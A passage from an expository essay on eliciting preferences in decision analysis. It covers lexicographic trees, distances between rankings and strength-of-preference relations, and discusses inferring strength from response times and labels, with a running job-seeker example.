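Here the four outcomes with both sectors open come first, whatever the United States does. The rest are ranked first by investment and then by pressure, and Mexico's choices about its sectors only break the remaining ties. No single option could head this list, because all eight outcomes with that option would then have to rank above all eight without it, or the reverse. A tree can represent any ranking if it has enough compound statements, since a statement can pick out a single outcome. But a tree that isolates outcomes one by one is no shorter than a plain list.

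The method therefore depends on people having preferences with a simple structure. Fraser asserts that they usually do, but gives examples rather than data. An analyst can test a proposed tree with pairwise questions. For Mexico, the most revealing question is whether it prefers the eighth-ranked outcome (American investment, political pressure and both sectors open) to the ninth (no investment, no pressure and both sectors closed). If it prefers the ninth, investment doesn't have the absolute priority that the tree gives it.

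Fraser compared payoffs, preference vectors and trees on a model of the conflict between Armenians and Azerbaijanis over Nagorno-Karabakh, with six parties, ten options and 1,024 outcomes. Payoffs would have filled a six-dimensional matrix of size 8 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4, with six numbers in each cell. Preference vectors needed six lists of 1,024 columns with ten digits each, or 61,440 digits in total. The trees needed six lists of ten statements each. Fraser's program, DecisionMaker, looked for outcomes that no party would move away from, given how the others could respond. On an IBM PS/2 with a 16 MHz processor, it took 3 minutes and 43 seconds with the vectors and less than half a second with the trees.

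The difference in computing time is now only of historical interest, but the saving in questions still matters. By the counting argument for sorting, a strict ranking of 1,024 outcomes can take about 8,770 pairwise questions, more than anyone would answer. A party whose preferences have the right form can instead arrange ten statements in a few minutes. Analysts of conflicts still collect preferences this way. *Belief Option Prioritization in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Hou, Ge and colleagues, 2025) notes that the result depends on the authenticity of the statements and their order.

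### How many criteria a ranking needs

Mandler asks how few yes/no criteria, applied in lexicographic order, can generate a given ranking. If the ranking has n groups of tied consequences, the answer is log2(n) rounded up.

This many criteria are enough because we can number the groups from 0 for the worst to n − 1 for the best and write the numbers in binary, with leading zeros so that all have the same length. The first criterion is whether the first digit is 1, the second is whether the second digit is 1, and so on. The larger of two such numbers has a 1 at the first position where they differ, so the criteria reproduce the ranking. Fewer criteria are not enough, because k yes/no criteria produce at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers, and consequences with the same sequence are tied.

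The job seeker's original ranking, a, b, c, d, has four groups, so two criteria are enough. If the temporary post is in her home region, the criteria could be "Is it a permanent post?" followed by "Is it a post in my region?" The consequences a, b, c and d then get 11, 10, 01 and 00. Asking about the region first would change the ranking to a, c, b, d.

Four criteria are enough to write down any ranking of sixteen outcomes, because Mandler's criteria can divide the outcomes into any two groups. Four of Fraser's single-option statements can describe only 384 rankings. For Fraser's compound example, though, Mandler's first criterion would be one that no one would come up with as a priority. It would have to pick out the top eight outcomes, which are those where both sectors are open, or the United States invests and applies pressure, or it invests without pressure and only the energy sector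 is open.

To rank sixteen outcomes on four criteria, the analyst must know how each outcome fares on each criterion, which takes 64 yes/no answers. The counting argument shows that no method can always find a strict ranking of sixteen items with fewer than 45. The criteria save effort for someone who already has them in mind, because she can choose between any two outcomes by checking at most four criteria.

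### The distance between two rankings

To measure how much a person's ranking has changed between two interviews, or how similar two people's rankings are, analysts usually count the pairs on which the rankings disagree. For strict rankings, this number is the Kendall tau distance. The rankings a, b, c, d and a, c, b, d are at distance 1, because they disagree only on b and c. A ranking of four consequences and its reverse are at distance 6, the maximum.

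Measuring the distance between rankings with ties requires deciding how much a tie counts. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (Kawashima and Sukegawa, 2026) defines the Kemeny–Snell distance by adding 2 for each pair in opposite orders, 1 for each pair that only one ranking ties, and 0 for each pair on which the rankings agree. The ranking a, {b, c}, d is therefore at distance 1 from both a, b, c, d and a, c, b, d, which are at distance 2 from each other. The distance is easy to compute because it equals the number of cells in which the two rankings' 0/1 tables differ. For strict rankings, it is twice the Kendall tau distance.

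Ha and Haddawy (1998), in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, measure the distance between two people's rankings as the proportion of pairs they rank differently, and count a tie against a strict preference as a full disagreement. By their measure, any two of these three rankings are 1/6 apart. They wanted to find the earlier user whose preferences are closest to a new user's, so that a system could use that person's preferences as a starting guess. The Kemeny–Snell distance seems better for respondents who may answer "equally good", because someone who calls two posts equal disagrees less with a person who prefers the first than someone who prefers the second does.

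Another common measure, Spearman's footrule, adds up how far each item's rank number differs between the two rankings and halves the total. In Ha and Haddawy's example, three people choose between a basketball game, a film and a blues pub. From best to worst, Xaviera ranks them pub, film, game; Yvette ranks them game, pub, film; and Zelda ranks them game, film, pub. The footrule puts Yvette and Zelda both at distance 2 from Xaviera. Counting the pairs on which two people disagree puts Yvette at 2 and Zelda at 3, because Yvette agrees with Xaviera that the pub is better than the film, while Zelda disagrees with her about every pair.

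The footrule also depends on the numbers chosen, and Ha and Haddawy point out that these are arbitrary. With 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the job seeker's consequences, swapping the top two moves her ranking as far as swapping the bottom two. With 100, 3, 2 and 1, which represent the same ranking, swapping the top two moves it 97 times as far. Counting pairs avoids this because it uses only the order, but it always treats the two swaps alike, even though only the top swap changes which post she would choose.

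## Comparing how strong preferences are

Suppose a firm offers the job seeker the permanent post abroad (b). If she declines, she has an even chance of getting the permanent post near home (a), and otherwise she gets the temporary post (c). She can't decide from her ranking alone, which is a over b over c. She should accept if b is almost as good as a, and decline if b is only slightly better than c.

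If she judges a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes, she should accept when u(b) > (u(a) + u(c))/2, which rearranges to u(b) − u(c) > u(a) − u(b). This means the step in utility from c up to b must be larger than the step from b up to a. Her ranking is only ordinal, so it doesn't show which step is larger.

### Exchanges and the strength relation

An exchange, written ab, means getting consequence a instead of consequence b. Jansen and colleagues record comparisons between exchanges in the strength relation, R2, which contains the pair (ab, cd) when getting a instead of b is at least as desirable as getting c instead of d. To fill in R2 directly, an analyst would ask questions such as "Which would be the bigger improvement for you: the post near home instead of the one abroad, or the temporary post instead of no post?"

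R2 compares only exchanges that are already in the preference relation R1, which are improvements and swaps between equally good consequences. Including losses would add no information, because if having a instead of b is a larger improvement than having c instead of d, then having b instead of a is a larger loss than having d instead of c.

The consequences and the two relations together form a preference system, [A, R1, R2]. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, required both relations to be transitive. The later definition drops that requirement, and a separate test identifies the reasonable systems. A system passes, and is called consistent, if some utility function reproduces both relations. R2, like R1, may be incomplete. If the job seeker can't say whether living near her family matters more to her than having some work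 rather than none, R2 contains neither (ab, cd) nor (cd, ab).

To see how much the questions can recover, suppose that her utilities for a, b, c and d are 100, 80, 30 and 0. The analyst can't see these numbers, and she may not be able to state them herself, but they determine her answers. The six improvements then have these sizes:

| Exchange | ad | bd | ac | bc | cd | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
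| Size | 100 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

She should accept the offer from abroad, because bc (50) is larger than ab (20). Someone with utilities of 100, 40, 30 and 0 ranks the options the same way, but his ab is 60 and his bc is only 10, so he should take the chance.

If a person maximizes expected utility, a complete R2 determines their preference between any two 50–50 gambles. A gamble between a and d is better than a gamble between b and c if u(a) + u(d) > u(b) + u(c), that is, if ab is larger than cd. For the job seeker, ab is smaller than cd, so she should choose the gamble between b and c.

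### The cost of asking directly

Jansen and colleagues calculate that a decision maker with ten consequences would have to answer 4,950 questions to specify R2, compared with 45 for R1. Ten consequences form 100 ordered pairs, and there are 4,950 ways to pick two of those pairs. The number of questions grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of consequences, so twenty consequences need about sixteen times as many.

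Most of these questions are unnecessary if the analyst already has a strict ranking. Ten of the 100 pairs match a consequence with itself and 45 are losses, which leaves 45 improvements and 990 comparisons between them.

Of the 990 comparisons, 450 follow from the ranking. If x is above y and y is above z, the exchange xz covers both smaller steps, so it must be larger than xy and yz. Only the comparison of xy with yz is open. With four consequences ranked w, x, y, z, the exchange wz is larger than xy for the same reason. The comparisons of wx with yz and of wy with xz are both open, but they always have the same answer, because both depend on whether u(w) + u(z) is greater than u(x) + u(y). So the analyst needs at most one question for each set of three consequences and one for each set of four. For ten consequences, that is 120 + 210 = 330 questions.

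| Consequences | All ordered pairs | Improvements only | Open once the ranking is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 300 | 45 | 15 |
| 10 | 4,950 | 990 | 330 |
| 20 | 79,800 | 17,955 | 5,985 |

In this example, two questions put all six exchanges in order because each answer also settles other comparisons. The analyst first asks the job seeker to compare ab with cd, and she says that cd is larger, which also puts bd above ac. He then asks her to compare bc with cd, and she says that bc is larger. Since ac includes bc, and ad includes all the others, the full order from largest to smallest is ad, bd, ac, bc, cd, ab.

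Someone with four strictly ranked consequences and no ties between exchanges needs at most four questions to order the exchanges by strength. The six exchanges would have 720 possible orders if they were unrelated. Only 16 of these respect the rule that a longer exchange is larger than the ones inside it, and only 10 fit some utility function. A computer count in Gerasimou's *Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) found 240 strict orders for four items, or 10 for each of the 24 rankings. For five items it found 13,680, or 114 for each ranking, compared with 3,628,800 conceivable orders of the ten exchanges.

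### Sorting sums

With ten consequences, an analyst who treats the 45 improvements as unrelated items can sort them by merge insertion in at most 189 questions. No method could do much better, because 45 unrelated items have about 2^186 possible orders. The rule about longer exchanges reduces the number of orders to just under 2^88, and the arithmetic of utility reduces it to fewer than 2^52.

The last figure comes from geometry. Ten utilities have nine gaps between neighbours, and only the proportions between the gaps matter, which leaves eight free numbers. Each of the 330 open questions defines a flat boundary in the eight-dimensional space of these numbers, and each region between the boundaries corresponds to one order of the exchanges. *Near-optimal linear decision trees for k-SUM and related problems* (Kane, Lovett and Moran, 2017) uses a standard formula for the largest number of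 regions a given number of boundaries can create. For 330 boundaries in eight dimensions, the formula gives a little under 2^52.

Sorting exchanges can take far more than the 52 or so questions given by the counting bound, even though that bound was nearly exact for ordinary sorting. The size of ab is u(a) + (−u(b)), the sum of a number from the list of utilities and one from the list of their negatives. Computer scientists have long studied the general problem of putting all n² such sums from two lists of n numbers in order, which they call sorting X+Y. According to the Open Problems Project, a catalogue of unsolved problems in geometry, the earliest reference is a 1976 paper by Michael Fredman, who credited the question to Elwyn Berlekamp. Kane and colleagues explain that the sums have so few possible orders that the counting argument gives a bound of only about n log n comparisons, yet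 Fredman proved that the number needed grows as n². *Optimal antimatroid sorting* (2025) also cites the problem as a case where the counting bound is not tight.

The questions therefore sometimes split the remaining orders very unevenly. If some question always eliminated at least a fixed share of them, a number of questions proportional to n log n would be enough. The 1/3–2/3 conjecture does not help here, because it concerns all the orders that fit a set of answers, and most of those are arithmetically impossible.

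Fredman's upper limit also applies to exchanges. His lower limit is for two unrelated lists, but exchanges use the same list twice, so the minimum for ten consequences could be well below 189.

Kane and colleagues' method gets past the n² barrier with only about n log² n questions, but some of these compare differences between sums. The job seeker's analyst would have to ask whether ab exceeds cd by more than ef exceeds gh, which involves eight consequences at once. A computer can answer such a question easily, but it is hard to imagine a person doing so reliably.

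The main open problem is how quickly a computer can sort the sums. Fredman's argument shows that about n² comparisons are enough, but it doesn't give a fast way to find them. In August 2026, *Sort X+Y in o(n^2 log n) time*, a page that tracks the problem, still listed it as open and described a 2025 preprint proposing a solution as unverified. The related 3SUM problem is to decide whether three of n numbers add up to zero. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams) presented an algorithm for it, discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude, that takes time proportional to n^1.9992 instead of n². Neither problem affects how many questions a person has to answer.

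The 22 ranking questions bring the total to 211, which is still a lot to ask of anyone. Jansen and colleagues therefore prefer to infer the strength of preferences from response times or labels.

### From strengths to utilities

Under certain conditions, an order of the exchanges determines a utility function almost completely. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin take the classical result from a 1971 book by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. It treats the strength relation as covering all ordered pairs, including losses, and in simplified form it needs five conditions:

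1. The relation on exchanges is complete and transitive.
2. If xy is at least as large as zw, then wz is at least as large as yx. (A larger gain is a larger loss in reverse.)
3. If xy is at least as large as x′y′, and yz is at least as large as y′z′, then xz is at least as large as x′z′.
4. If xz is larger than vw, and vw is larger than yz, there is a consequence f such that fz is exactly as large as vw. This condition is known as solvability.
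5. Equal steps, repeated often enough, exceed any exchange, however small the steps are.

Then there is a utility function u such that xy is at least as large as zw exactly when u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w). Any other such function has the form m·u + t, with m positive. So, as with temperature, we can choose only the zero and the size of the unit. Economists call such a utility function cardinal.

The proof resembles measuring a table with a short stick. It takes a small exchange as the unit and builds a sequence of consequences, starting from the worst, in which each is one unit better than the last. The number of steps needed to reach x approximates u(x), and a smaller unit gives a closer approximation. Solvability ensures that the next consequence always exists, the fifth condition ensures that the count ends, and the third ensures that equal steps add up to equal distances wherever they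 start.

The job seeker's four consequences don't satisfy solvability. With ab as the unit, the first step up from d would need a post worth 20, but no post lies between d at 0 and c at 30. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, notes that on a finite set this approach works only if neighbouring consequences are all equally far apart, so the utilities are in effect 3, 2, 1, 0. There is no reason to expect equal spacing in most real decisions.

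A utility function may exist without solvability. In 1964 Dana Scott found the exact condition for finite sets, which rules out any collection of answers whose inequalities add up to a contradiction, with the same total on both sides. For example, someone violates it by saying that cd is larger than ab and that ac is larger than bd, because the first answer requires u(b) + u(c) > u(a) + u(d) and the second requires the reverse.

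The utilities are then much less precise. The job seeker's order of exchanges shows only that bc is larger than cd and cd is larger than ab. If we fix u(a) at 100 and u(d) at 0, then u(b) can be anything between 66⅔ and 100, and u(c) anything between 0 and 50. Her true values are 80 and 30, but 95 and 35 would produce the same answers.

Even a complete order of the exchanges doesn't settle whether she should choose b for certain or a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a and a 10 per cent chance of d. The gamble is worth 90, so she should take it if u(b) is 80 and refuse it if u(b) is 95.

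Ties between exchanges help determine her utilities. If she finds ab, bc and cd equally large, her utilities must be evenly spaced. If she instead finds ab as large as bc, and ac as large as cd, the three gaps must be in the proportions 1 : 1 : 2. Her utilities must then be 4, 3, 2 and 0, apart from a change of zero or unit, even though solvability fails. Gerasimou's 2020 paper suggests that even spacing is the only finite case in which utility is cardinal, which is too strong.

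### Whether strength means anything apart from choice

When the job seeker takes a over b, an observer can see that she prefers a, but no single choice of this sort shows that ab is a larger improvement than cd. Strength of preference therefore looked like an appeal to private feelings to economists who wanted to base utility on choices alone. In 1936 the Austrian mathematician Franz Alt gave conditions under which an order of the exchanges yields a cardinal utility function. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet published another set of conditions in 1955. Both sets relied on solvability, and neither proof showed that people's judgements of strength reflect anything beyond what they say.

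Gambles are one way to connect strength of preference to choice, since a choice between two even chances compares two exchanges. In a 2016 essay on Suppes, Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin argued that utility could represent differences in preference and still have a basis in choices. The usual objection, which Gerasimou traces to Kenneth Arrow and others in the 1950s, is that choices between gambles also reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose the job seeker is cautious and evaluates gambles with the numbers 100, 89, 55 and 0, which are ten times the square roots of her hidden utilities. She prefers c for certain to an even chance of b or d, because 55 is more than 44.5. An analyst who infers strengths from gambles will conclude that cd is larger than bc, but if he asks her directly, she will say that bc is larger.

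Direct questions avoid this problem, but it returns when the analyst uses the answers to advise someone about uncertain options. Jansen and colleagues ask about strength without mentioning risk, then average the resulting utilities over what might happen. An analyst using this method would advise the cautious job seeker to take the gamble that she would refuse. One can defend the advice by claiming that rationality requires her to weigh her chances by the strengths of her preferences, but that claim needs a separate argument.

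Other kinds of behaviour can serve as evidence of strength. Gérard Debreu showed in 1958 how to derive cardinal utility from choice frequencies, assuming that someone who chooses a over b more reliably than c over d prefers a to b more strongly than c to d. This fails for large differences. The job seeker would always choose b over d and a over c, so her choices can't show which preference is stronger. Gerasimou's 2019 paper also lists willingness to pay, response times, physical effort and brain activity. Each needs an assumption that links it to strength, and each has other causes. A person may pay more because she is rich, or respond slowly because she is tired.

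*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) proves that if some utility function represents a strength relation, the relation contains exactly the same information as a ranking of the items together with a ranking of pairs by how far apart the two items are. Ordinary choices can supply the ranking of the items, so behavioural data are needed only to rank the pairs.

Stated strengths of preference can turn out to be wrong even without behaviour to check them against, because they may not fit any utility function. Suppose someone ranks five consequences and then tosses a coin to answer the 20 comparisons of exchanges that the ranking leaves open. Only 114 of the 1,048,576 possible sets of answers fit a utility function, so she would pass this test about once in 9,200 attempts. A respondent who passes has judgements with some structure, but they might have little to do with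 her preferences, since she could pass by comparing differences in salary.

Another objection is that people can compare exchanges, but not as precisely as cardinal utility implies. With utilities of 100, 80, 30 and 0, bc is exactly two and a half times as large as ab, a ratio people don't seem able to judge. The economist Kaushik Basu added in 1982 that if utility takes every value in an interval, a person who can compare exchanges must also be able to compare the differences between exchanges, then the differences between those, and so on without end. Kane and colleagues' sorting method needs few comparisons because it asks these same questions. The objection is convincing against the classical theorem but weaker against a finite preference system, where the analyst keeps every utility function that fits the answers and the ratio of bc to ab can be any number greater than one.

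Asking for comparisons spares people from producing numbers. *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities* (Gerasimou, 2020) cites voting experiments by Baujard and colleagues in which different rating scales led to different results.

In 1938 Paul Samuelson wrote the strength of a preference as a function of two consequences, s(a, b). Treating s as a difference of utilities requires the further assumption that it is additive, meaning that s(a, c) = s(a, b) + s(b, c). Someone could order all her exchanges without satisfying this. Gerasimou therefore drops additivity and requires only that if a is better than b and b is better than c, then s(a, c) is at least as large as both s(a, b) and s(b, c). Any strictly increasing relabelling of the positive values, with the negative values mirrored, represents the same judgements, so the numbers are purely ordinal. Even a strict ordinalist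 has to accept some comparisons of strength, because Baccelli showed in 2024 that any ordinal utility function implies certain comparisons that no relabelling can reverse. For ten consequences, these are the 450 comparisons that follow from the ranking.

The weaker model fits more people's preferences. For each ranking of four consequences, it allows all 16 orders of preference strength, while additivity allows 10. With five consequences, it allows 768 instead of 114. It also takes more questions. With ten consequences, it allows just under 2^88 orders, so finding the right one requires at least 88 questions.

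In exchange, the analyst gives up utilities and some of the advice he could base on them. Suppose the job seeker says that cd is larger than ab but that ac is larger than bd, which the weaker model permits. If she then has to choose between an even chance of a or d and an even chance of b or c, her first answer favours the chance of b or c, and her second favours the chance of a or d.

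## Recording strength by response time or by label

Asking directly about exchanges takes many questions, so Jansen and colleagues propose two ways to learn the strength relation while asking only which of two consequences the decision maker prefers. In time elicitation, the analyst times each answer and treats a faster answer as a stronger preference. In label elicitation, the decision maker grades each preference, for example as weak, medium or strong.

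### Timing the answers

Response time might reveal how strong a preference is, because similar things are harder to rank. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a jewellery trader who can rank two very different gems with the naked eye but needs special tools, and more time, for two that are nearly alike.

The analyst shows the job seeker a pair, starts a clock, and builds R1 from her answers as before. If she prefers a to b, he also records her response time, t(ab). If she finds them equally good, he ignores the clock and gives both (a, b) and (b, a) a maximum time, longer than any he measured for a strict preference. At the end he puts (ab, cd) into R2 whenever R1 contains both exchanges and t(ab) is at most t(cd).

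Suppose the job seeker's time in seconds is always 100 divided by the size of the exchange.

| Exchange | ad | bd | ac | bc | cd | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Time (s) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.00 |

Sorting the times gives the full order of her exchanges, and the analyst never asked her to compare two of them.

This works if her times satisfy Assumption 1, which has three parts:

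- She answers faster about one pair than about another exactly when the first exchange is strictly larger.
- She takes equally long exactly when the two exchanges are equally large.
- The maximum time belongs to ties and to nothing else.

Under this assumption, R1 and R2 match her true preferences if the analyst asks about every pair. If he asks about only some pairs, what he records is still true but omits some of her preferences.

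The second part is difficult to satisfy in practice. A clock that measures milliseconds will rarely record the same time twice, so exchanges of equal size will nearly always appear unequal. This loses useful information, because ties between exchanges can determine the proportions between utilities.

### Times for pairs nobody asked about

If the analyst skips questions whose answers follow by transitivity, he learns that the job seeker prefers a to c but has no time for that pair. Jansen and colleagues fill the gap with Assumption 2. Whenever she strictly prefers i to j and j to k,

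1/t(ij) + 1/t(jk) = 1/t(ik),

which rearranges to

t(ik) = t(ij) · t(jk) / (t(ij) + t(jk)).

In the example, ab takes 5 seconds and bc takes 2, so the rule gives 5 × 2 / (5 + 2) = 1.43 seconds for ac, as in the table. It gives 1.25 seconds for bd, and combining ac with cd gives 1 second for ad. Three timed answers are therefore enough to order all six exchanges.

Assumption 3 covers ties. If b and c are equally good, the job seeker takes as long to prefer a to b as to prefer a to c, and as long to prefer b to d as to prefer c to d.

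The rule works because it treats the reciprocal of a time as a difference in utility. The reciprocals for ab, bc and cd are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting them in turn from u(a) = 1 gives u(b) = 0.8, u(c) = 0.3 and u(d) = 0, which are her hidden utilities divided by 100. The same construction proves that, under Assumptions 1 to 3, her preference system is consistent whenever R1 is transitive.

An analyst who uses merge insertion on ten strictly ranked consequences asks about all nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking. The response times for those pairs determine the times for the other 36 pairs, so 22 timed answers could replace the 211 questions needed to ask about everything.

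But Assumption 2 is much stronger than Assumption 1, since it treats response time as a cardinal measure of utility. Suppose the job seeker needs one extra second per question to read it and press a key. Her times for ad, ab, bc and cd become 2, 6, 3 and 4.33 seconds. The order of the times is unchanged, so Assumption 1 still holds. If the analyst asks about a and d first, and then about the three neighbouring pairs, he measures 2 seconds for ad and calculates 1.77 seconds for bd. He concludes that bd is the larger improvement, which is impossible because ad includes bd. To avoid this, he would have to estimate the extra second and subtract it.

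Algorithm 1 as printed also needs a correction because, after a tie, it gives the maximum time to every pair it infers from that tie. Suppose the job seeker prefers a to b in five seconds and then says that b and c are equally good. By Assumption 3, ac should also get five seconds, and the paper's explanation of the method gives the same result. The printed algorithm instead gives ac the maximum time, as if she were indifferent between a and c.

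Jansen and colleagues recommend checking that Assumptions 2 and 3 hold at least approximately before using the shorter procedure. As a safeguard, they also suggest using the calculated times to reach a provisional decision and then asking the decision maker to confirm the comparisons that decision depends on.

### Evidence that close choices are slow

People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, call the relation between the difficulty of a choice and the time it takes the chronometric function. The relation also holds for preferences, as John Dashiell found with colours in 1937. The drift-diffusion model, a standard account in psychology, explains it by supposing that people accumulate noisy evidence about the options until the balance in favour of one reaches a threshold. If the options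 are nearly equal in value, the balance moves slowly, so people spend the most time on the choices that matter least to them.

Moffatt (2005), in *Stochastic Choice and the Allocation of Cognitive Effort*, used data from an experiment on risky choices to test whether people take longer to decide when they are close to indifference. He estimated each subject's risk aversion from her choices, calculated how close she was to indifference on each problem, and used that closeness to explain her decision times. His model also included the complexity of the problem, the money at stake and the subject's experience with the task. Subjects spent significantly more effort, measured by decision time, on problems where they were close to indifference.

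Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, looked for the same pattern in four sets of data.

| Choice | People | Questions each | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure amount or gamble, each question based on earlier answers | 61 | 30 | none |
| Sure amount or gamble, fixed questions | 39 | 276 | none |
| $25 now or more money later | 41 | 216 | 3 s |
| Two ways of dividing money with a stranger | 30 | 120 | 10 s |

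In all four, times were longest when the person's other choices implied that she was indifferent.

They also examined how much a single response time reveals. The first experiment began by asking all 61 people whether they would accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, and 44 refused. Those who refused faster tended to be more averse to losses over all 30 questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43. So a single time gives some information, but not much. If times and loss aversion were jointly normal, response times with this correlation would correctly order two randomly chosen people by loss aversion about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

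Response times also predicted which choices people would repeat. When people faced the same gambles a second time, the choices they reversed had originally taken 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for those they repeated.

They found that very slow answers came almost exclusively from people near indifference, while fast answers occurred at every strength of preference. A slow answer is therefore good evidence of a weak preference, but a fast answer is poor evidence of a strong one. This is a problem for time elicitation, which treats both as equally reliable.

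*Neural Dynamics of Processing Probability Weight and Monetary Magnitude* shows how noisy single response times can be. Participants took 0.78 seconds on average to choose between a 20 per cent chance of 50 yuan and a 66 per cent chance of 15 yuan, which have almost the same expected value. When the second prize was 40 yuan, they all chose it, in 0.55 seconds on average. The standard deviation for the close choice was 0.61 seconds, nearly three times the difference between the averages. If both sets of times were lognormal, a common shape for response times, a close choice would take longer than a clear one only about 58 per cent of the time. Part of the spread probably comes from differences between people, which would not affect an analyst who times one person.

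Most of this evidence concerns decisions that take a few seconds. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that it may not apply to slower, more complex ones, such as comparing two jobs. There is some evidence that it does. Card and colleagues found in 2024 that journal editors take longer to decide on submissions of borderline quality.

### What else makes people slow

Slow reading or constant caution does little harm to Assumption 1, because the analyst compares a decision maker's response times only with one another. Several influences that vary from question to question are more serious.

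Practice can have a large effect on response times. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), subjects took 20.7 seconds per problem over their first 15 decisions and 8.1 seconds over their last 15. In our example, the job seeker takes 1.5 times as long over ab as over cd. If the analyst asked about cd early and ab late, a practice effect of that size would make ab the faster response. Some warm-up questions would reduce this effect.

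People also choose faster when all the options are good. The job seeker might therefore decide between two permanent posts more quickly than between a temporary post and no post, even though cd is the larger exchange. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* attributes this effect to how well the options fit the task. Participants picked the best item in half of the trials and the worst in the other half, where unattractive items suited the goal better. The analyst may therefore get different strengths depending on whether he asks which post is better or which is worse.

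Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, note that people also respond more slowly when they are unsure how much they value the options. If the job seeker knows her home region well but has never visited the city abroad, she may hesitate over every question about b, including those where her preference is strong.

Response time also depends on how the options are presented. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), a treatment meant to make amounts harder to judge raised the average time for comparing two numbers from 1.36 to 2.6 seconds. A long description of one post could also slow responses.

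These influences add time, but difficulty can also make people faster. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) models a person who gathers information until gathering more is not worth the effort. She decides quickly when the problem is very simple, because the answer is soon clear, and also when it is very complex, because thinking longer would hardly help. A quick answer could therefore mean she gave up. Someone who knows the analyst is timing her can also choose her speed deliberately, for example to hide how much she wants a post.

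### Repeating the questions

Repetition reduces the noise, but it still matters how the times are summarized. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the difference in utility between two options fluctuates from one occasion to the next. A person chooses whichever option has the higher utility at the time, and chooses faster when the difference is larger. They show that under these assumptions, comparing average or median times can give wrong answers.

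Suppose the job seeker answers the question about a and b 100 times and chooses a 80 times. If the fluctuations are symmetric, the difference was above its average on 50 of the 100 occasions, and these must be the 50 fastest of her 80 choices of a. The time that corresponds to the average difference is therefore the 62.5th percentile (50/80) of her times for choosing a. In general, if she chooses an option with frequency p, the right percentile is 1/(2p) as a fraction. This is the 83rd percentile if she chooses a 60 times, and the median only if she always chooses a.

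If the link between difference and speed is the same for every pair, comparing these percentiles puts the exchanges in order of size. The analyst also needs to know only that a larger difference gives a faster answer.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested the method on two existing sets of choices between lotteries, with 60 and 30 participants. They predicted each person's choices between lotteries using only her choices and response times when each was paired with a reference lottery. If she preferred two lotteries to the reference but chose the first faster, in the sense just defined, they predicted she would prefer the first to the second.

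The predictions from response times were right for 76 per cent of choices in one data set and 72 per cent in the other. Standard methods that fit a utility function without using times were right for at most 60 and 59 per cent. The response-time method had earlier predicted 81 per cent of choices between snacks. This is good evidence that times contain information about the size of exchanges, although some of the predictions did not need it. If a person prefers one lottery to the reference and the reference to another, the prediction follows from transitivity alone.

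The method lost its advantage when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tried to predict how often people would choose each lottery, a task that required a stronger assumption about the fluctuations. In one data set, its average error was 21 percentage points, compared with 14 for the best standard method.

The number of repetitions is the main obstacle for an analyst. Participants answered each question 48 times in one data set and 20 times in the other. Asking 22 ranking questions 20 times each would take 440 questions, more than twice as many as asking about all the exchanges directly.

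More recent work uses response times as one piece of evidence among others. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) includes them in a statistical model of a decision maker's pairwise comparisons. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses them to compare the preferences of groups in surveys, where different people can supply the repeated answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them as a signal of preference strength when training reward models, AI models that learn from people's choices how to score outputs. All three approaches seem more realistic than Assumption 1, which requires every response time to be in the right order.

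### Labelling the answers

Jansen and colleagues propose label elicitation for decision makers who reject the assumptions about response time. The decision maker assigns each ordered pair (x, y) one label from {n, c, 0, 1, ..., r}, where the analyst chooses r in advance.

- 0 means that x and y are equally good.
- 1 to r mean that she prefers x to y, and a higher number means a stronger preference.
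- c means that she prefers x to y but cannot say how strongly.
- n means that x is not at least as good as y.

The paper introduces n as the label for incomparability, but its Assumption 4 also gives n to (b, a) when she prefers a to b. Therefore, a and b are incomparable only if both (a, b) and (b, a) have the label n. The analyst can ask about each pair once and fill in the label for the reverse pair.

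R1 contains every pair with the label c, 0 or a positive number. R2 contains (ab, cd) if ab has a higher number than cd, or if both have 0. R2 contains no comparisons involving an exchange with the label c.

With three labels, the job seeker might answer as follows.

| Label | Exchanges | True sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong) | ad, bd | 100, 80 |
| 2 (medium) | ac, bc | 70, 50 |
| 1 (weak) | cd, ab | 30, 20 |

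Six exchanges form 15 pairs. The labels determine the order within the 12 pairs whose exchanges have different labels, but not within the other three, which are ad with bd, ac with bc, and cd with ab.

An analyst who assumes that she has a utility function can settle these comparisons as well. The exchange ad includes bd, and ac includes bc, so ad is larger than bd and ac is larger than bc. For the last comparison, bd is strong and ac only medium, so u(b) − u(d) > u(a) − u(c). Rearranging gives u(c) − u(d) > u(a) − u(b), so cd is larger than ab. This last result depends on where the boundary between labels falls. If she had also called ac strong, he could not tell whether cd or ab was larger.

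### What the labels guarantee

Three assumptions connect the labels with the decision maker's true preferences.

Under Assumption 4, her labels describe R1 correctly, meaning that she uses 0 exactly for ties, n in both directions exactly for incomparable pairs, and c or a positive number exactly for strict preferences.

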